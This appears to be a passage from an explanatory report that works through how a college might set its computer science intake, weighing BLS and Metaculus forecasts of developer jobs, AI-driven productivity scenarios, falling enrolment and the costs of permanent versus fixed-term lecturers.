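The number of developers may be harder to project than employment in the average large occupation. BLS's projection for 2024 was about 23% too low. If its projection for 2035 is too high by the same percentage, there will be about 10% fewer developers than in 2025, which is almost exactly the Metaculus median. That median therefore implies a BLS error about as large as the one for 2024.

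#### Add scenarios for productivity and demand

The college can apply the earlier formula, G × A^(e − 1), where A is the factor by which output per developer grows and e is the price elasticity of demand. This example assumes customers would want 20% more software by 2035 even at today's prices, so G is 1.2. The table gives the change in developer jobs for two values each of A and e.

| Output per developer by 2035 | Weak response to lower prices (e = 0.5) | Strong response (e = 1.2) |
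|---|---|---|
| 50% higher, about the pace before 2022 | −2% | +30% |
| Three times as high | −31% | +49% |

Faster productivity growth makes both the best and the worst case more extreme. Growth of 49% is conceivable, since developer jobs grew by 51% from 2014 to 2024. But it would require sellers to pass on all their savings to customers and developers to do all the extra work, and AI makes the second condition doubtful. The college decides to plan for a change of between −30% and +25%.

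#### Compare the range with the rivals

Both the BLS projection and the Metaculus median are inside the range. However, Metaculus forecasters see roughly a one-in-four chance of a fall larger than 30%, so the college should not treat the low end of the range as the worst case. It also should not average the BLS and Metaculus figures and plan for no change. The average would hide the disagreement, and the two aren't independent, because Metaculus forecasters can read the BLS projection.

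#### Turn jobs into openings

Graduates need openings, and the number of openings varies far more than the number of jobs. BLS expects about 4.5% of developers and testers to leave their occupation each year. The next table applies that rate to developers and adds or subtracts the yearly change in employment.

| Change in developer jobs, 2025–35 | Jobs in 2035 | Average openings a year |
|---|---|---|
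| +25% | 2,147,000 | 130,000 |
| +10.2% (BLS) | 1,893,000 | 99,000 |
| No change | 1,718,000 | 77,000 |
| −10.4% (Metaculus median) | 1,539,000 | 55,000 |
| −30% | 1,202,000 | 14,000 |

The top of the range has 1.8 times as many jobs as the bottom, but nine times as many openings. A 10% fall in jobs would leave 44% fewer openings than BLS's projected growth would. The actual numbers would vary from year to year, and experienced people from other occupations would take some of the openings.

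#### Write down what would change the range

The college should decide in advance which evidence would make it change its range, so that it doesn't explain away bad news later. It could write down three rules:

1. If the official count for 2027 is below 1,606,000, the low Metaculus figure for that year, cut the top of the range from +25% to +10%. If it is above 1,761,000, the high figure, raise the bottom from −30% to −10%.
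2. If output per developer grows by more than 12% a year for two years, which is the pace at which it would triple in a decade, widen the range at both ends. If spending on software falls at the same time, lower only the bottom.
3. If fewer than half of the college's own graduates find software work within a year, reduce the intake even if the national figures look good.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and another college might choose different ones. The official count will probably do little to show which forecast is better before the college has to act. Steady growth at the BLS rate would give +2.0% for 2027, which is inside the crowd's middle range, so a count near that figure would fit both forecasts. The 2027 count should come out in August 2028. By then the college will have taught one class for a year and filled most of its places for the next.

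### How the fall in enrolment changes the picture

The college's graduates will probably compete with far fewer graduates from other colleges. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, so students were choosing other subjects, such as health, which grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. These figures are preliminary, and the final ones come out in January.

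The latest fall in computer science enrollment was the second large one in a row. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that four-year programs had 148,886 computer science students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. A further 12.4% fall from the 2025 figure would leave about 181,000 students, 22% below the 2024 peak but still 21% above 2018.

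These totals understate the coming fall in graduates, because most of the students in them enrolled in earlier years. Suppose a program has four classes of 100 students. One class graduates, a new one enrolls, and the total falls by 12.4%, from 400 to about 350. If nobody changes subject, the new class has only about 50 students. In practice, some of the fall comes from older students who switch to other subjects, but that also reduces the number of graduates.

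Carleton College in Minnesota has a drop of this size, with 73 computer science majors in their final year and 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch. At Stanford, the number of graduates has already begun to fall. Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, reports that the university awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than the year before, a fall of almost 14%.

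Smaller classes could matter as much to a graduate as the number of jobs, but the fall in enrolment would offset only a moderate decline in openings. If the national graduating class of 2031 were half its present size, 55,000 openings a year would give each graduate slightly better odds than 99,000 would give today's class. With 14,000 openings, each graduate in the smaller class would have less than a third of the odds that today's class would have with 99,000.

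Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University in Utah, told MarketWatch that lower enrolment and renewed demand could eventually create a shortage of graduates. Neumont sells computer science degrees, so Reed has an interest in saying this, but the cobweb model also predicts a shortage if students are only reacting to a bad year for hiring. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the lower enrolment to uncertainty about AI.

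The college can't tell whether students are overreacting to AI or are right about it. It also doesn't know how many students other colleges will admit in 2027, and those students will graduate at the same time as its own. If many colleges expand because they read about a coming shortage, the shortage won't happen.

### Commitments and their costs

#### Betting on one number

A college that trusted the 10.2% forecast might construct a building and hire permanent staff. During the boom of the 2010s, Dartmouth College planned a $200 million expansion to house its computer science department. The number of computer science majors peaked at 263 in 2021, a year before the building opened, and had dropped to 212 by 2026. Dartmouth still has about two and a half times as many majors as in 2013, so the building remains useful. But a college that had expanded to match the peak would now be paying for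 empty places.

Staff can be harder to adjust than space. Several faculty members told MarketWatch that departments that rushed to hire around 2023 now have more instructors than they need. Brian Rosenberg, a former president of Macalester College, pointed out that a college can do little to redeploy ten computer science professors with tenure, a permanent post that is very hard to end.

Relying on the Metaculus median is risky too. Suppose the college cuts its intake to 100 and lets half its lecturers go. If hiring recovers, the college will have few graduates to offer and will need years to rebuild. Meanwhile, the students it admits may get a worse education. At the University of Michigan in early 2024, nearly 1,200 students took one computer science course, and a teaching assistant had to limit each student who asked for help to five minutes.

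#### Shorter commitments

If the college wants to add 100 places, it can hire ten more lecturers on fixed-term contracts instead of permanent ones. Suppose a permanent lecturer costs $150,000 a year and a fixed-term one costs 20% more, because the college has to offer higher pay and recruit more often. The table gives the total cost over eight years.

| Contracts | Students keep filling the places | Students stop coming after two years |
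|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Fixed-term | $14.4 million | $3.6 million |

Fixed-term contracts cost an extra $2.4 million if demand lasts and save $8.4 million if it fades. They are therefore cheaper on average if the chance of demand fading is above 22% (2.4 ÷ 10.8). After two years of double-digit falls in national enrolment, the college should probably put the chance higher than that.

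Besides the expense, lecturers who expect to leave in two years have less reason to develop new courses, and a subject changing this fast needs new courses more than most subjects do.

#### Broader degrees

The college could also teach all its computing, data and engineering students together for two years and let them specialise in 2029. When dividing them among subjects, it would then need to forecast only two years ahead to their graduation, instead of four, and it would have the official count for 2027.

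Employers' expectations give some support to choosing a broad degree. In the World Economic Forum survey, more than half of growing jobs combined three or more broad groups of skills, compared with 14% of declining ones. But a broad degree leaves less time for specialised courses, and a graduate with two years of them may lose a junior developer job to someone with four. A broad degree is little help if AI reduces hiring in data and engineering as well.

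Broad degrees also make permanent staff less risky. If half of the ten extra lecturers could teach statistics or engineering students when computer science shrinks, fixed-term contracts would be worth their extra cost only if the chance of demand fading were above 38%. A college that broadens its degrees can therefore afford more permanent lecturers, who have time to develop the courses.

#### A yearly review with a limit

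Each year, the college could apply its three rules and adjust the next intake. The review would take some staff time, but the greater danger is overreacting, which would worsen swings in supply. Michael Clarkson, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warned against reacting instantly to what students want, because good courses take a lot of investment. Limiting yearly changes to 15% would keep the intake from changing sharply in response to the latest news. But if jobs did collapse, the college would need about four years to halve its intake and would admit too many students in the meantime.

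For 2027, the college's best choice is to keep its 200 places, make the first two years broad and delay adding the extra 100. If the BLS forecast is right, the college will have turned away up to 100 students a year who could have found work as developers, though it can still admit more from 2028. If jobs fall by 30%, most of its students will still be able to choose another subject in 2029.
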